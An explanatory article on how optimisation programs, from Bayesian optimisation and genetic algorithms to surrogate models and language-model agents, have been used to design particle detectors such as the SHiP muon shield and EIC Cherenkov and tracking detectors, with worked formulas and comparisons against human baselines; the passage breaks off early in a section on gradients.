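# Particle detectors designed with AI: the work behind the September 2026 Nature review

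## What the Nature review reported and what designing a particle detector involves

On 2 September 2026 the journal *Nature* published "Designing physics experiments with artificial intelligence", a review of research in which computer programs search for good ways to set up an experiment. The review covers several fields, including particle detectors, the instruments that record particles from accelerator collisions or from space so that physicists can work out what the particles were and how much energy they carried. *Sztuczna inteligencja pomoże projektować eksperymenty naukowe?*, an article on the Polish science-news site KopalniaWiedzy.pl, names four of the review's authors: Mario Krenn and Jonathan Klimesch of the University of Tübingen, Lukas Heinrich of the Technical University of Munich, and Philipp Haslinger, who works on quantum technology and electron microscopy. This account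 is based on published descriptions of the review and on the original detector papers.

The review's main finding is a comparison of AI designs with human ones. *L'IA conçoit désormais des expériences de physique inattendues*, an article by Adrien (2026) on the French site Techno-Science, reports that the review covers quantum optics, particle detectors, antennas for neutrinos and gravitational-wave detectors, and that in several of the studies the AI designs match or beat those of specialists. The University of Vienna's *Artificial Intelligence Suggests New Physics Experiments*, an announcement dated 3 September, makes the stronger claim that in a number of fields AI can come up with set-ups that measure more precisely than those people have designed. "Several studies" is the safer reading. Neither wording shows how large the gains are for detectors in particular, or exactly what the programs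 had to beat.

Krenn began working on the subject as a student in Vienna, when neither he nor his group could find an arrangement of optical components that would show the quantum effects they wanted. He described the available parts mathematically, left an algorithm running overnight and found a proposed set-up in a file the next morning. Close analysis confirmed that it worked, KopalniaWiedzy.pl reports. Almost the same method applies to detectors. People list the components, state a goal and some constraints, and a program tries out combinations in simulation. The difference is that a computer can calculate the outcome of a small optical set-up very quickly, whereas simulating one candidate detector can take a processor days.

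### The parts of a detector

A large collider detector is a set of instruments nested around the point where the beams meet. *Tutorial 7* (Flowerdew, 2014), a teaching text that uses the ATLAS detector at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) as its example, gives the usual order, with trackers closest to the collision, calorimeters around them, and muon detectors on the outside. Trackers come first because they should disturb particles as little as possible. Calorimeters stop nearly everything, and the main charged particles that get through are muons, heavier relatives of the electron, so the muon detectors go last.

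A tracker consists of thin sensor layers that record points along a charged particle's path. A magnetic field bends the path, and the radius of the bend gives the momentum through p = 0.3·B·R, where B is the field in tesla, R is the radius in metres and p is the momentum in GeV/c. (The GeV is the usual unit of energy in particle physics; a proton at rest has roughly one.) Particles with more momentum bend less. Over a metre of path in a field of 2 tesla, the arc of a 10 GeV particle bulges about 7.5 millimetres from a straight line, and that of a 100 GeV particle only 0.75 millimetres, so the same error in locating a point causes ten times the percentage error in momentum. More layers would record more points but also add material, which deflects particles at random. The Particle Data Group's *Particle Detectors at Accelerators* (2026), the standard reference, leaves this scattering out of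 its table of typical resolutions and warns that its figures are only rough approximations for new designs.

Calorimeters measure a particle's energy by absorbing the particle. An incoming electron, photon or hadron (a particle made of quarks, such as a proton or pion) strikes dense material and sets off a cascade of secondary particles, called a shower. The shower's total signal grows with the original particle's energy. According to lecture notes from the doctoral network IDPASC (2017), the measurement destroys the particle, and nearly all the energy ends up as heat, which gives calorimeters their name. Calorimeters detect neutral as well as charged particles, and their relative precision improves as the energy rises, according to the same notes. Some consist of crystals that both absorb the shower and emit light. Many others are sampling calorimeters, which alternate plates of absorber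 with plates of sensor, so only the part of the shower that crosses the sensor plates leaves a signal.

Cherenkov detectors help to identify particles. Light moves more slowly in a gas or a solid than in empty space, and a charged particle that travels faster than light does in the material emits a cone of light. The opening angle θ of the cone follows cos θ = 1/(nβ), where n is the material's refractive index and β is the particle's speed as a fraction of the speed of light in empty space. Speed and momentum together give the particle's mass, which identifies its type. In aerogel, a very light solid, with n = 1.05, a pion starts to emit light at a momentum of 0.44 GeV/c and the heavier kaon only at 1.54 GeV/c. Between those values, a particle that emits light can't be a kaon. At higher momenta both emit light and the difference between their angles shrinks, until a gas with a lower index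 separates them better. Designers have to choose the index, the thickness of the material and the position of any mirrors.

A shield keeps unwanted particles away from the instruments and takes no measurements itself. It absorbs some particles, but muons penetrate metres of iron, so it uses magnets to bend them aside. A good shield lets few particles through without becoming too long, too heavy or too expensive.

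### From a drawing to a score

Designers simulate a detector's performance because they can't measure it before the detector is built. The standard software, Geant4, takes a description of shapes and materials and follows each particle through them in short steps. At each step, it uses known probabilities to choose at random what happens next. The particle may lose a little energy, scatter, or radiate a photon, and a photon may turn into an electron and a positron. The program then follows the new particles in the same way. The calculation is slow because one high-energy particle entering a calorimeter can produce thousands of others.

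The simulation outputs a list of energy deposits in the sensors, and another program turns these into the electronic signals that a real detector would produce. Reconstruction works backwards from the signals. It discards those below a threshold, groups neighbouring calorimeter cells into clusters, joins tracker points into paths, and assigns each object a particle type and an energy. The simulation also records the particles that went in, so designers can score the design by comparing the reconstructed energy with the true energy.

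*Designing particle physics experiments with artificial intelligence* (Figalli, Qasim and colleagues, 2026), a shorter review with a confusingly similar title that covers only detectors, sets this out formally. A detector is a list of components, D = {C₁, C₂, …, C_N}, and each component is a list of parameters, C_n = [p₁, p₂, …, p_K]. Parameters can be continuous, like a thickness in millimetres, whole numbers, like a count of layers, or categories, like the choice between two sensor materials. A score function S(D) assigns each detector a number, called the objective, which depends on the simulation, the reconstruction, the physics analysis and the cost. The task is to find the D with the highest score among those that satisfy the engineering constraints.

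### What a calorimeter's resolution depends on

For calorimeters the objective is often the energy resolution, the typical error σ divided by the energy E. Physicists describe it with three terms:

σ/E = a/√E ⊕ b ⊕ c/E

The sign ⊕ means adding in quadrature, which is taking the square root of the sum of the squared terms. *Hadronic energy resolution of a highly granular scintillator-steel hadron calorimeter* (2012) uses this form. It comes from the CALICE collaboration, which develops finely divided calorimeters. Another CALICE paper, *Shower development of particles with momenta from 1 to 10 GeV* (2013), explains the letters. The stochastic term a covers statistical fluctuations in the detection of the shower. The constant term b comes mainly from imperfect calibration and instabilities. The noise term c is the noise from the electronics and matters mostly at low energies.

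If a = 10% (with E in GeV), b = 1% and noise is negligible, then for a 100 GeV particle a/√E is 10%/10 = 1%, and the two terms combine to 1% ⊕ 1% = √2%, or about 1.4%. A designer who could afford to halve one of the two terms would get the following.

| Energy | a = 10%, b = 1% | a halved to 5% | b halved to 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 GeV | 3.3% | 1.9% | 3.2% |
| 100 GeV | 1.4% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
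| 1,000 GeV | 1.05% | 1.01% | 0.6% |

At 100 GeV the two improvements reduce the error by the same amount. At 10 GeV only the first is worth making, and at 1,000 GeV only the second. A search program set to minimise the error will therefore produce different calorimeter designs for different energies. People choose the energy beforehand, and that choice is a decision about physics.

Reasonable calorimeter designs can differ widely in energy resolution. *Response Uniformity of the ATLAS Liquid Argon Electromagnetic Calorimeter* (2007) gives a stochastic term of about 11.4% and an overall constant term of about 0.7% for ATLAS modules in a test beam. Together these give a resolution of 1.3% at 100 GeV before noise, close to the worked case. For the crystal calorimeter of CMS, the other large general-purpose detector at the LHC, *Performance and Operation of the CMS Electromagnetic Calorimeter*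 (2009) quotes 2.8% and 0.3%, or about 0.4% at the same energy. This difference does not make ATLAS the worse detector, because a calorimeter also has to survive radiation, fit inside the surrounding parts of the detector and stay within a budget, and the resolution formula does not include those requirements.

Each term depends on something a designer can change. The *ALICE EMCal Physics Performance Report* (2010), which covers a calorimeter for another LHC experiment, says that the resolution of a sampling calorimeter varies roughly as √(d/f), where d is the thickness of the scintillator plates (the sensor plates, which light up) and f is the fraction of the energy they sample. Halving the thickness of all the plates, including the absorber, leaves f unchanged and reduces the sampling error by a factor of √2. A stochastic term of 10% that came entirely from sampling would drop to about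 7%, but the same depth would contain twice as many layers to build and read out. The constant term in the ALICE calculations comes mostly from showers leaking out of the calorimeter. A deeper stack would reduce this leakage but take up space that the surrounding systems also need.

Reconstruction software also affects these numbers. The CALICE measurements of 2012 give a stochastic term of 57.6% for hadrons. Weighting the energy deposits in different parts of a shower differently during reconstruction lowers it to 44.3%, an improvement of nearly a quarter with the same steel and scintillator. So when an AI design is compared with a human one, part of the difference in score comes from the software if the reconstruction suits one detector better than the other.

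### How specialists settle a design

Specialists normally arrive at the existing design, called the baseline design from here on, through many rounds of trial. Figalli and colleagues describe detector design so far as a largely manual process in which a team picks a configuration, simulates it, studies the result and picks another, over many years. Teams usually divide the work by area, with one group on the tracker and another on the calorimeter, so nobody optimises the whole detector. ATLAS and CMS grew out of ideas from the 1980s, and collaborations of several thousand people took them through decades of such iterations.

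Within each round, specialists usually scan a few design parameters, holding everything else fixed and running the simulation at a grid of points (Anzalone, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics*). *Exploring the Boundaries of Differentiable Radiation Transport and Detector Simulation* (2026) similarly describes the tradition as manual tuning or grid searches over limited design spaces. Scans handle interacting parameters poorly. In Anzalone's example, the division of a calorimeter into layers along its depth affects the algorithm that combines tracker and calorimeter signals, which affects the reconstruction of jets (sprays of hadrons from a single quark or gluon), which affects every analysis that uses jets. A scan that varies the layers and holds the algorithm fixed will miss a good pairing of the two.

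Detector designers usually have to balance several objectives. *On the Codesign of Scientific Experiments and Industrial Systems* (2026) lists cost, cooling and readout alongside performance as quantities that designers trade against each other. A team that does not want to decide in advance how much extra cost a gain in resolution is worth, for example, can look for the Pareto front, the set of designs that cannot improve on one objective without getting worse on another. People then choose from that set.

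The manual approach has strengths. Specialists test a baseline design against a handful of plausible bad scenarios, such as a misaligned sensor or an unexpected background. They also know many requirements that never enter a score function, including room for cables, mechanical tolerances and limits on radiation. A program applies only the constraints that somebody has written down. A higher score than the baseline's is therefore evidence of a better detector only as far as the score captures what the experiment needs.

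### Why nobody can try every design

Computers are patient, so one might hope to simulate every possibility and keep the best. A small example shows how badly this fails. Suppose a calorimeter has 50 slots along its depth and the budget pays for 10 sensor layers. The number of ways to place them is

50! / (10! × 40!) = 10,272,278,170

or about 10 billion. At one hour of simulation each, a single processor would need roughly 1.2 million years, and ten thousand processors working in parallel would still need more than a century. One hour is also generous, since Anzalone puts a full Geant4 simulation of one candidate at hours to days of processor time. Figalli and colleagues speak of billions of simulated particle trajectories for each evaluation.

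Allowing two sensor thicknesses for each layer in the example multiplies the number of layouts by 2¹⁰, to more than 10 trillion. If the sensors have a single thickness but the number of layers can vary along with their positions, there are 2⁵⁰ layouts, about a million billion. Real detectors are far more complex, and Anzalone estimates that each of the main subsystems in ATLAS or CMS has hundreds of free parameters.

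Even with a fixed layout, the number of simulations grows quickly with the number of parameters. A grid with ten values for each of three parameters takes 1,000 simulations. At an hour each, they would take one processor about six weeks, which is practical. Ten parameters with ten values each would take 10 billion simulations, the same order of magnitude as the layer puzzle. Specialists therefore scan only a few parameters at a time.

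The problem is manageable because most of those billions of candidates are not worth simulating. Ten layers placed together at the back of a calorimeter will measure badly, and moving one layer by one slot will usually change the score very little. A method that learns from the designs already simulated can therefore skip huge regions of the design space. Bayesian optimisation, for example, fits a statistical model to past trials and uses it to choose the next one. Other methods reduce the computation each trial needs, or calculate directly which small change would raise the score. None of these methods checks every design, so they normally cannot guarantee the best possible detector and can only support the claim that a design is better than a named baseline on a named objective.

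### How much freedom the program receives

"AI designed a detector" can describe very different amounts of work, depending on what people decided before the program started. There are three degrees of freedom to distinguish.

In *parameter tuning*, people fix the layout, which specifies the detector's components, how many there are, and their order and place. The program then searches for the best design parameters, such as thicknesses, angles and exact positions. In the notation of Figalli and colleagues, the list of components stays the same and only the parameters p of each component change. An improvement shows that specialists had not found the best values for their layout, but it cannot show that the layout itself was wrong, because the program could not change it.

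*Layout search* lets the program also choose the number, kind and arrangement of components, so N and the categories can change. Adrien considers this the real novelty of the work in the *Nature* review. A classical method optimizes parameters chosen in advance, while a more ambitious one also selects the elements, their connections and their positions. Many techniques that suit tuning work poorly here because layers come in whole numbers, so a design can't change smoothly from nine layers to ten. The layer puzzle above is the simplest form of layout search.

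*Proposing a whole detector concept* leaves more to the program than the other two cases, in which people supply a list of permitted components and choices. Here the program, in practice a large language model, draws up the list itself, picks a technology for each part and gives reasons. One example is *Considerations for an Integrated Detector Design at FCC-ee* (June 2026), on a detector for a proposed electron–positron collider. An AI produced the initial concepts, including the reasons for each subsystem's technology, and revised them in an exchange with the human author. *GRACE* (2026) describes an AI agent that extracts the design of an existing detector from a published paper, builds its own Geant4 simulation and suggests changes, such as moving light sensors towards the corners and edges of the volume. This task is narrower than designing a complete detector, but the agent was not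 given a list of parameters to vary.

The kind of AI does not determine how much freedom it has in the design. Chung and Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Detector Co-design and Optimization in Vertically Integrated Full Simulations*, also use a language model, but their agents worked on a crystal calorimeter whose concept and target resolution people had already specified. The agents proposed geometries within that concept and reached the best measured region with fewer simulations than trying every option would have taken. By the definitions used here, this is closer to tuning a detector than to inventing one.

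More design freedom also makes a fair comparison harder. When a program tunes the thickness of plates in a fixed calorimeter, the baseline is the same calorimeter with the old thicknesses, and one simulation chain can evaluate both. A new concept may need a new simulation, a new reconstruction and a new cost estimate, and each of these can favour one design over the other. According to the FCC-ee study, its concepts are not final designs and several of its conclusions still need detailed simulation.

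## Tuning fixed layouts with Bayesian optimisation, from 2017

Much of the work on parameter tuning relies on Bayesian optimisation. In 2017 a group from Moscow and London applied it to a magnetic shield of about 1,900 tons for a planned experiment at CERN. Two years later, physicists preparing a collider in the United States applied it to a Cherenkov detector.

### How the method picks the next design

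The search begins with a few designs spread across the permitted ranges of the design parameters. The program simulates and scores each one, fits a statistical model to the scores, and uses the model to choose the most promising untried design. It then simulates and scores that design and refits the model with the result. This cycle normally repeats until the score stops improving or the computing time runs out. Filatov, Baranov and colleagues (2017) described the cycle in *Gaussian Processes and Bayesian Optimization* to the collaboration planning the CERN experiment.

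The usual model is a Gaussian process. For any untried design, it gives a bell curve of possible scores, whose mean μ is the predicted score and whose standard deviation σ is the uncertainty of the prediction. The model assumes that similar designs get similar scores, so the correlation ρ between two designs' scores is close to 1 when the designs are nearly identical and falls towards 0 as they become less alike.

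Suppose that before any simulation the model expects every design to score 2.5, give or take 0.5, and that the first simulated design scores 3.0. If the simulation has no random noise, the prediction for an untried design is

μ = 2.5 + ρ(3.0 − 2.5) and σ = 0.5√(1 − ρ²)

A close neighbour with ρ = 0.9 gets a predicted score of 2.95 with an uncertainty of 0.22. A very different design with ρ = 0.1 gets 2.55 with an uncertainty of 0.50, almost unchanged because the one simulation provides little information about it. With many simulated designs, the same calculation needs a table of the correlations between every pair. The computation needed to solve it grows with the cube of the number of designs, so doubling that number makes each fit eight times slower.

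The program then needs a rule for choosing. Always taking the highest μ would keep it close to the best design it already has, and always taking the highest σ would waste simulations on bad regions. A common compromise is *expected improvement*:

EI = (μ − f*)Φ(z) + σφ(z), with z = (μ − f*)/σ

Here f* is the best score so far, and z is the number of standard deviations by which the prediction exceeds f*. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of its bell curve at z. The formula gives the average gain over f* across all the scores the design might have. A score below f* counts as zero gain, since the designers would keep the old best.

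In an invented example, the best score so far is 3.0. Candidate A has μ = 3.1 and σ = 0.1, so z = 1 and EI = 0.1 × 0.841 + 0.1 × 0.242 ≈ 0.108. Candidate B has μ = 2.9 and σ = 0.5, so z = −0.2 and EI = −0.1 × 0.421 + 0.5 × 0.391 ≈ 0.153. The method therefore tries B, although its predicted score is below the current best. A has an 84% chance of beating 3.0 and B only 42%, but if B does beat it, the average improvement is about 0.36, against 0.13 for A. If B's σ were 0.3, its EI would drop to about 0.076 and the method would try A.

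### A magnetic shield for SHiP

SHiP, the Search for Hidden Particles, is a planned experiment in which 400 GeV protons from CERN's Super Proton Synchrotron will hit a dense target. Physicists hope that a few collisions will produce unknown particles that interact very weakly, pass through the shielding and decay in a vessel beyond it. Each burst of beam will also produce about 10¹¹ muons. The shield has to reduce this number by a factor of about a million, according to Kurbatov, Ratnikov and Ursov (2024) in *Multi-parameter detector optimization*.

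One large magnet can't keep all the muons out of the detector. Magnetic field lines form closed loops, so every magnet has a return field in the opposite direction, and a muon on its way out can cross that field and bend back into the detector, as a page from KIT, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, explains. Muons of different energies also take different routes. *Physics Instrument Design with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes high-energy muons leaving along a long, simple curve, while slower ones may zigzag through several magnets. A change that keeps out more of one group can therefore let in more of the other.

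The 2017 layout was a row of eight magnets. *SHiP shield optimization* (Filatov, 2017) describes the shape of each magnet with seven numbers, which makes 56 design parameters. Specialists had worked out the baseline design by hand, and it weighed about 1,900 tons at roughly $4,000 a ton. *Active µ-Shield R&D* (Golutvin and Dijkstra, 2017) reported that the shield in SHiP's software came from a simple tracing simulation, and that optimisation with full Geant4 was the next step. If that shield was the baseline, as seems likely, the Bayesian search benefited from a better simulation as well as a better search method.

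Lantwin (2018), in *Optimisation of the SHiP muon shield*, gives the objective, which in this case is a loss, so lower is better:

L = [1 + exp(10(W − W₀)/W₀)] × [1 + Σχ]

W is the weight of the shield and W₀ is the weight of the baseline. Each muon that reaches a sensitive plane behind the shield adds a value χ between 0 and 1, which depends on its charge and where it hits. Kurbatov and colleagues, who used a similar formula, explain that a plain count of muons would respond less to small changes in the shield. Any shield above 3,000 tonnes received a loss of 100 million, which ruled it out.

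The weight bracket equals 2 at the baseline weight, 8.4 for a shield 20% heavier and 1.08 for one 25% lighter. It can never fall below 1, so removing more steel beyond that point barely lowers it. By choosing this bracket, people had in effect decided roughly how much weight the program should try to save.

The simulations were slow and noisy. Lantwin reports that nearly identical shields could perform very differently, and that entirely different muons got through with another random seed. Filatov cut the sample from 17.8 million muons to 485,000, keeping mainly the troublesome ones. The programs ran on 1,600 processor cores at the Russian internet company Yandex and tried up to 100 designs at once.

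After 5,000 designs, Filatov had a shield 25% lighter than the baseline that stopped muons about equally well. At the quoted price, this saves nearly $2 million. In March 2018, Lantwin reported a new optimum that weighed 1,280 tonnes, against 1,720 for the baseline. Filatov may have used the same baseline but given its weight in US short tons, as 1,720 tonnes is about 1,900 short tons. Lantwin's new shield also needed a weaker field, 1.7 tesla instead of 1.8. Its muon figure in the full simulated sample was 42 ± 6, against 70 ± 15 for the baseline. The difference of 28 has an uncertainty of about 16, so the saving in weight is much better established than the reduction in muons.

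By 2021 the layout had six magnets and 42 parameters, and the shield weighed about 1,400 tonnes, according to *The SHiP experiment at the proposed CERN SPS Beam Dump Facility* (2021). *Global Optimisation of Black-Box Functions with Generative Models in the Wasserstein Space* (2024) notes that a design from Bayesian optimisation was approved for construction. In the same paper, another global search almost matched the Bayesian shield within 300 designs. It also found lighter and more compact shields, but these let more muons through.

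SHiP then had to fit into an existing underground hall, which left 30 metres for the shield instead of 35. Kurbatov and colleagues first shortened every magnet by the same proportion, and the muon rate rose fourfold. The first half of the shorter shield no longer bent the fastest muons far enough, so they passed through the gap in the fourth magnet instead of its steel. In a second manual version, they left the first three magnets unchanged and shortened only the last three. This halved the rate of high-energy muons compared with the uniformly shortened shield, but slightly increased the rate of slower ones.

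Bayesian optimisation reduced the total rate from 160 kHz for the second manual version to 65 kHz, at almost the same weight. The largest reduction was in muons below 10 GeV. The 2.5-fold improvement is impressive, but the manual version was a quick adaptation of a shield tuned for a different length, and specialists with more time might have done better. The result also shows a weakness of finely tuned designs, since the old shield performed best only at its original dimensions and a change in the hall meant running the whole search again.

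### The dual-radiator Cherenkov detector

The Electron-Ion Collider (EIC), planned for Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, will collide electrons with protons and heavier nuclei. Its physicists need to tell pions from kaons over a wide range of momenta, so the dual-radiator ring-imaging Cherenkov detector (dRICH) has a layer of aerogel at the entrance and a tank of gas behind it. Mirrors focus the Cherenkov light from both into rings on shared light sensors, and the size of a ring gives the angle of the light cone.

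Cisbani, Del Dotto and colleagues (2019), in *AI-optimized detector design for the future Electron-Ion Collider*, kept this layout and tuned eight parameters. *Artificial Intelligence for Imaging Cherenkov Detectors at the EIC* (2022) calls the study the first automated, parallel procedure of its kind for the collider. The score depends on how many standard deviations separate the two particle types:

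Nσ = |⟨θ_K⟩ − ⟨θ_π⟩| √N_γ / σ_θ

⟨θ_K⟩ and ⟨θ_π⟩ are the average Cherenkov angles for kaons and pions, N_γ is the average number of detected photons, and σ_θ is the error in the angle measured from a single photon. Detecting more photons helps because their errors average out. A higher refractive index gives more photons but brings the two angles closer together, so the best aerogel balances these two effects.

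The objective had to cover both materials. The physicists chose one momentum for each, 14 GeV/c for the aerogel and 60 GeV/c for the gas, where the baseline design separated pions from kaons by about three standard deviations. They then took the harmonic mean of the two separations N₁ and N₂, h = 2/(1/N₁ + 1/N₂). This average is low if either value is low, so a design scores well only if both materials separate the particles well.

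The optimised design raised the separation from 3.0 to 3.16 standard deviations at 14 GeV/c, and from 2.8 to 3.30 at 60 GeV/c. The combined score rose from 2.9 to 3.23, or about 11%, well above the roughly 2% of random noise in the simulation. If physicists draw the line between the particles halfway between the two average angles, and the errors follow a bell curve, the share of wrong identifications falls from 6.7% to 5.7% at 14 GeV/c and from about 8% to 5% at 60 GeV/c. The separation stays at three standard deviations or more up to 13.5 GeV/c in the aerogel, compared with 12.5 for the baseline, and up to 64 GeV/c in the gas, compared with 58.

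The gas improved more because its main error came from the geometry of the mirror and sensors, which the program could adjust. In the aerogel, light of different colours leaves at slightly different angles, and moving a mirror does little to correct this.

| Design parameter | Range searched | Value chosen | Range without significant loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror radius | 290 to 300 cm | 300.0 cm | 296.2 to 300.0 cm |
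| Mirror centre, radial position | 125 to 140 cm | 130.5 cm | 127.8 to 132.7 cm |
| Mirror centre, position along beam | −305 to −295 cm | −299.8 cm | −302.0 to −298.0 cm |
| Sensor shift, radial | −5 to 5 cm | −2.8 cm | −4.7 to 0.4 cm |
| Sensor shift, sideways | −5 to 5 cm | 5.0 cm | −5.0 to 5.0 cm |
| Sensor position along beam | −105 to −95 cm | −95.0 cm | −96.85 to −95.0 cm |
| Aerogel refractive index | 1.015 to 1.030 | 1.030 | 1.025 to 1.030 |
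| Aerogel thickness | 3 to 6 cm | 6.0 cm | 4.6 to 6.0 cm |

The last column, a by-product of the statistical model, shows that the sideways position of the sensors hardly matters and that engineers could use over a centimetre less aerogel without a clear loss. Five of the eight chosen values lie at the edge of the permitted range. This is harmless only for the sideways shift, so a better detector may well exist outside the limits that people set.

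Simulating and analysing one design took about ten minutes on one processor core. A grid with ten values for each of the eight parameters would have taken 50 cores nearly four decades. The Bayesian search ran 20 designs at a time and met its stopping criteria after about 55 rounds, or 1,100 designs. A random search was still far from the optimum after 2,000 designs.

Cisbani and colleagues claim an improvement only within the assumptions of their simulation. They simulated one particle at a time, although a real collision would send many through the detector, and evaluated the design at angles between 5 and 15 degrees, although the detector covers angles up to 25. Prototype tests had only just begun.

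### When one score is not enough

Using the harmonic mean requires deciding how much each material matters before the search begins. In the dRICH search, separation improved in both the gas and the aerogel at first, but eventually any further gain in the gas came with a loss in the aerogel. A team with different physics goals might have preferred a different balance between the two, and a search for the Pareto front would have given it a range of trade-offs to choose from.

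Suppose calorimeter A has an energy error of 3% and costs $10 million, B has an error of 2% and costs $14 million, and C has an error of 3.5% and costs $12 million. A is cheaper and more precise than C, so it *dominates* C, and designers can discard C. B is more precise than A but costs more, so neither dominates the other, and both are on the Pareto front.

A program can measure the quality of a whole front by its *hypervolume*, the size of the region of outcomes that its designs dominate, up to an agreed reference point. With a reference of 4% and 16 million, A covers an area of 1 × 6 = 6 and B covers 2 × 2 = 4. They overlap by 2, so together they cover 8. C adds nothing because its area lies within A's. Bayesian optimisation can then choose the design with the largest expected increase in hypervolume, just as it chooses the one with the largest expected improvement when there is a single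 score.

The EIC physicists first used a Pareto front on a large scale for the tracker of ECCE, a proposed detector that became the reference design for the collider. In *AI-assisted Optimization of the ECCE Tracking System at the Electron Ion Collider*, Fanelli, Papandreou and colleagues (2022) used a genetic algorithm instead of Bayesian optimisation because it was quick to set up, ran many searches in parallel and could handle objectives that jump abruptly. The algorithm kept a population of 100 designs and combined and altered them to make 30 new ones. It then simulated the new designs, ranked all the designs by dominance and discarded the worst. Among equally ranked designs, it discarded those with close neighbours to keep the front spread out.

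Eleven parameters set the radii of two barrel layers and the positions of nine disks along the beam. The three objectives were the error in momentum, the error in angle and the fraction of tracks that the reconstruction missed, with both errors expressed relative to a baseline design. Neighbouring disks had to be at least 10 centimetres apart, and the program penalised sizes that did not fit a whole number of sensors. Evaluating each design took 120,000 simulated pions, and a complete search took about 10,000 core-hours.

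Between searches, people made the larger design choices. In the summer of 2021 they ran separate searches for different combinations of sensor technology, compared the fronts and chose the technologies. *Design of Detectors at the Electron Ion Collider with Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes the final decisions as ones for the physics, detector and computing teams to discuss. From September they used a more realistic model with cables, cooling and supports, and found that many particles crossed a lot of support material between the barrel and the disks, which spoiled the measurement of those particles.

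A side project also varied the angle of the conical support. The resulting design lines the material up with the collision point, so it blocks a smaller range of directions. Fanelli and colleagues tested this on D⁰ mesons, short-lived particles that decay into a pion and a kaon, selecting decays with at least one product at roughly 25 to 40 degrees from the beam. The new design measured the D⁰ mass over 10% more precisely and found about the same share of the mesons. Mass precision was not one of the search's objectives, so this is a better test than the search's own scores. But both trackers in the comparison came from the AI-assisted procedure, so the gain is the benefit of varying the support angle and does not show how far the program outperformed specialists working alone.

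Comparisons with the earliest ECCE concept are even less clear. The later trackers measure momentum better almost everywhere, but the early concept looks better than the proposal design in the region between the barrel and the disks. Fanelli and colleagues attribute this to the early simulation, which left out much of the material there. The less realistic simulation favours the older design, the reverse of what probably happened with the SHiP shield.

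### AID2E and the present collider detectors

AID2E, a project funded by the US Department of Energy, is building shared software for searches of this kind. Its main application is ePIC, the detector planned for the EIC at an estimated cost of $300 million. In *AI-Assisted Detector Design for the EIC (AID(2)E)*, Diefenthaler, Fanelli and colleagues (2024) made Bayesian optimisation with several objectives their first choice and kept a genetic algorithm for problems with many parameters or sudden jumps. A system developed for the ATLAS experiment distributes the simulations among computing centres, because running them on one computer at a time would take too long.

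The project returned to the dRICH, now in the form planned for ePIC. Seven parameters described the radius of the aerogel disk and the positions and curvatures of the mirror and the sensor surface. Two strict limits kept the mirror close to the back wall and the sensors inside their box. The two objectives were pion/kaon separation close to the beam and farther from it, each averaged over momenta of 15 and 40 GeV/c. The search began with 50 simulated designs and converged after about 150, out of 200 simulated in all.

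Some designs on the front outperformed the existing geometry in this preliminary study. But the existing geometry was already close to the best for particles near the beam, so most of the room for improvement was elsewhere. This modest result is probably typical, since a baseline that specialists have refined for years leaves less to gain than the adapted SHiP shield did. AID2E was also tuning the positions of four tracking disks in B0, a small detector further along the beam line, where the magnetic field is uneven. Better momentum resolution in B0 can reduce the share of particles that the calorimeter behind the disks detects.

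Kelleher and Vossen (2026), in *ML for the hKLM at the 2nd Detector*, used AID2E to study a calorimeter for a possible second EIC detector. The calorimeter, made of alternating steel and scintillator plates, would measure neutrons and distinguish muons from pions. The existing design had 14 layers, each with 5.55 centimetres of steel and 2 of scintillator, so steel made up about 74% of the thickness. The search varied this share and the number of layers, which is strictly part of the layout, but kept the repeating order of the plates fixed.

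The search had four objectives: the error in neutron energy and the quality of muon identification, each at low and high energy. For every design, the software generated new data and trained two neural networks from scratch for reconstruction, so the baseline had no advantage in that step. The search began with 15 designs and continued in batches of five.

Muon identification worked best with as much steel as possible. The best steel share was about 60% for low-energy neutrons and about 75% for high-energy neutrons. With more layers, the calorimeter needed less steel to reach the same performance. The sixteen designs that Kelleher and Vossen list have 14 to 18 layers and 48% to 93% steel. None of them is best overall, and the existing steel share is close to the best value for high-energy neutrons. The collaboration can use these results to see what it would give up by favouring one kind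 of particle over another.

### Where the method runs out

Bayesian optimisation works best with fewer than ten design parameters and a score that changes smoothly, according to Kurbatov and Ratnikov (2025) in *Muon Shield optimization for SHiP experiment as HTC MC task*. Their problem had 42 parameters. With an ordinary Gaussian process, the 2024 SHiP search overtook random guessing only after 900 rounds, and a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory could handle only about 1,800. Kurbatov and colleagues got further with two modified models. One assumes that only a few parameters matter much, and it found promising regions after about 200 rounds. The other bases its predictions only on the most similar designs, which allowed 5,000 rounds, and people then examined the best results by hand. Since 2020, researchers have also refined the shield with learned local models that show which small changes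 would help.

Adding objectives causes similar problems. Diefenthaler and colleagues tested their software on an artificial problem with a known Pareto front and counted a search as successful once its hypervolume came within 5% of the true value. With four objectives and 50 or 100 parameters, the search had not succeeded after 1,000 designs. They regard four objectives as the practical maximum for the Bayesian version.

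The objective can also be an imperfect measure of what physicists want to know. SHiP's muon term is a quick substitute for how clearly a signal would stand out after the full analysis. Dorigo, Vischia and colleagues (2026) discuss it in *On the Co-Design of Scientific Experiments and Industrial Systems* as an example of a sensible shortcut. In their experience, such shortcuts often improve on the baseline but miss what a joint search over hardware and analysis software could find. The 2025 version of SHiP's objective adds a penalty for muons that reach a separate neutrino detector and stops rewarding further reductions once the muon rate is good enough.

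A fixed layout also prevents the program from finding some improvements. The optimiser found the better ECCE support after people had made the angle of the cone a parameter. For SHiP, people proposed replacing the first three magnets with one short superconducting magnet of about 5 tesla, which reduced the parameters from 42 to 29. No setting of the old 42 parameters would have produced this shield, but Bayesian optimisation could then tune it.

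## Replacing the slow simulation with a learned model, 2020 to 2026

Bayesian optimisation worked poorly with the 42 design parameters of the SHiP shield. In 2020 a different method found a better shield with about as many simulations. It trains a neural network, called a *surrogate*, to imitate the slow simulation near the current design, then uses the surrogate to calculate which small changes would improve the score. Later studies applied surrogates to calorimeters, and some trained the surrogate to predict only the final score, without the details of each particle.

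### What a gradient adds to a search

The gradient of a score is a list of slopes, one for each design parameter. Suppose a calorimeter's energy error falls by 0.2 percentage points for every extra millimetre of scintillator and rises by 0.1 for every extra millimetre of absorber. A program with these two slopes can thicken the scintillator a little, thin the absorber by half as much, recalculate the slopes for the new design and repeat. This procedure is called *gradient descent*. With 42 parameters, each step adjusts all 42 at once. Without slopes, a program has to find out by trial which parameters matter and which way to change them.

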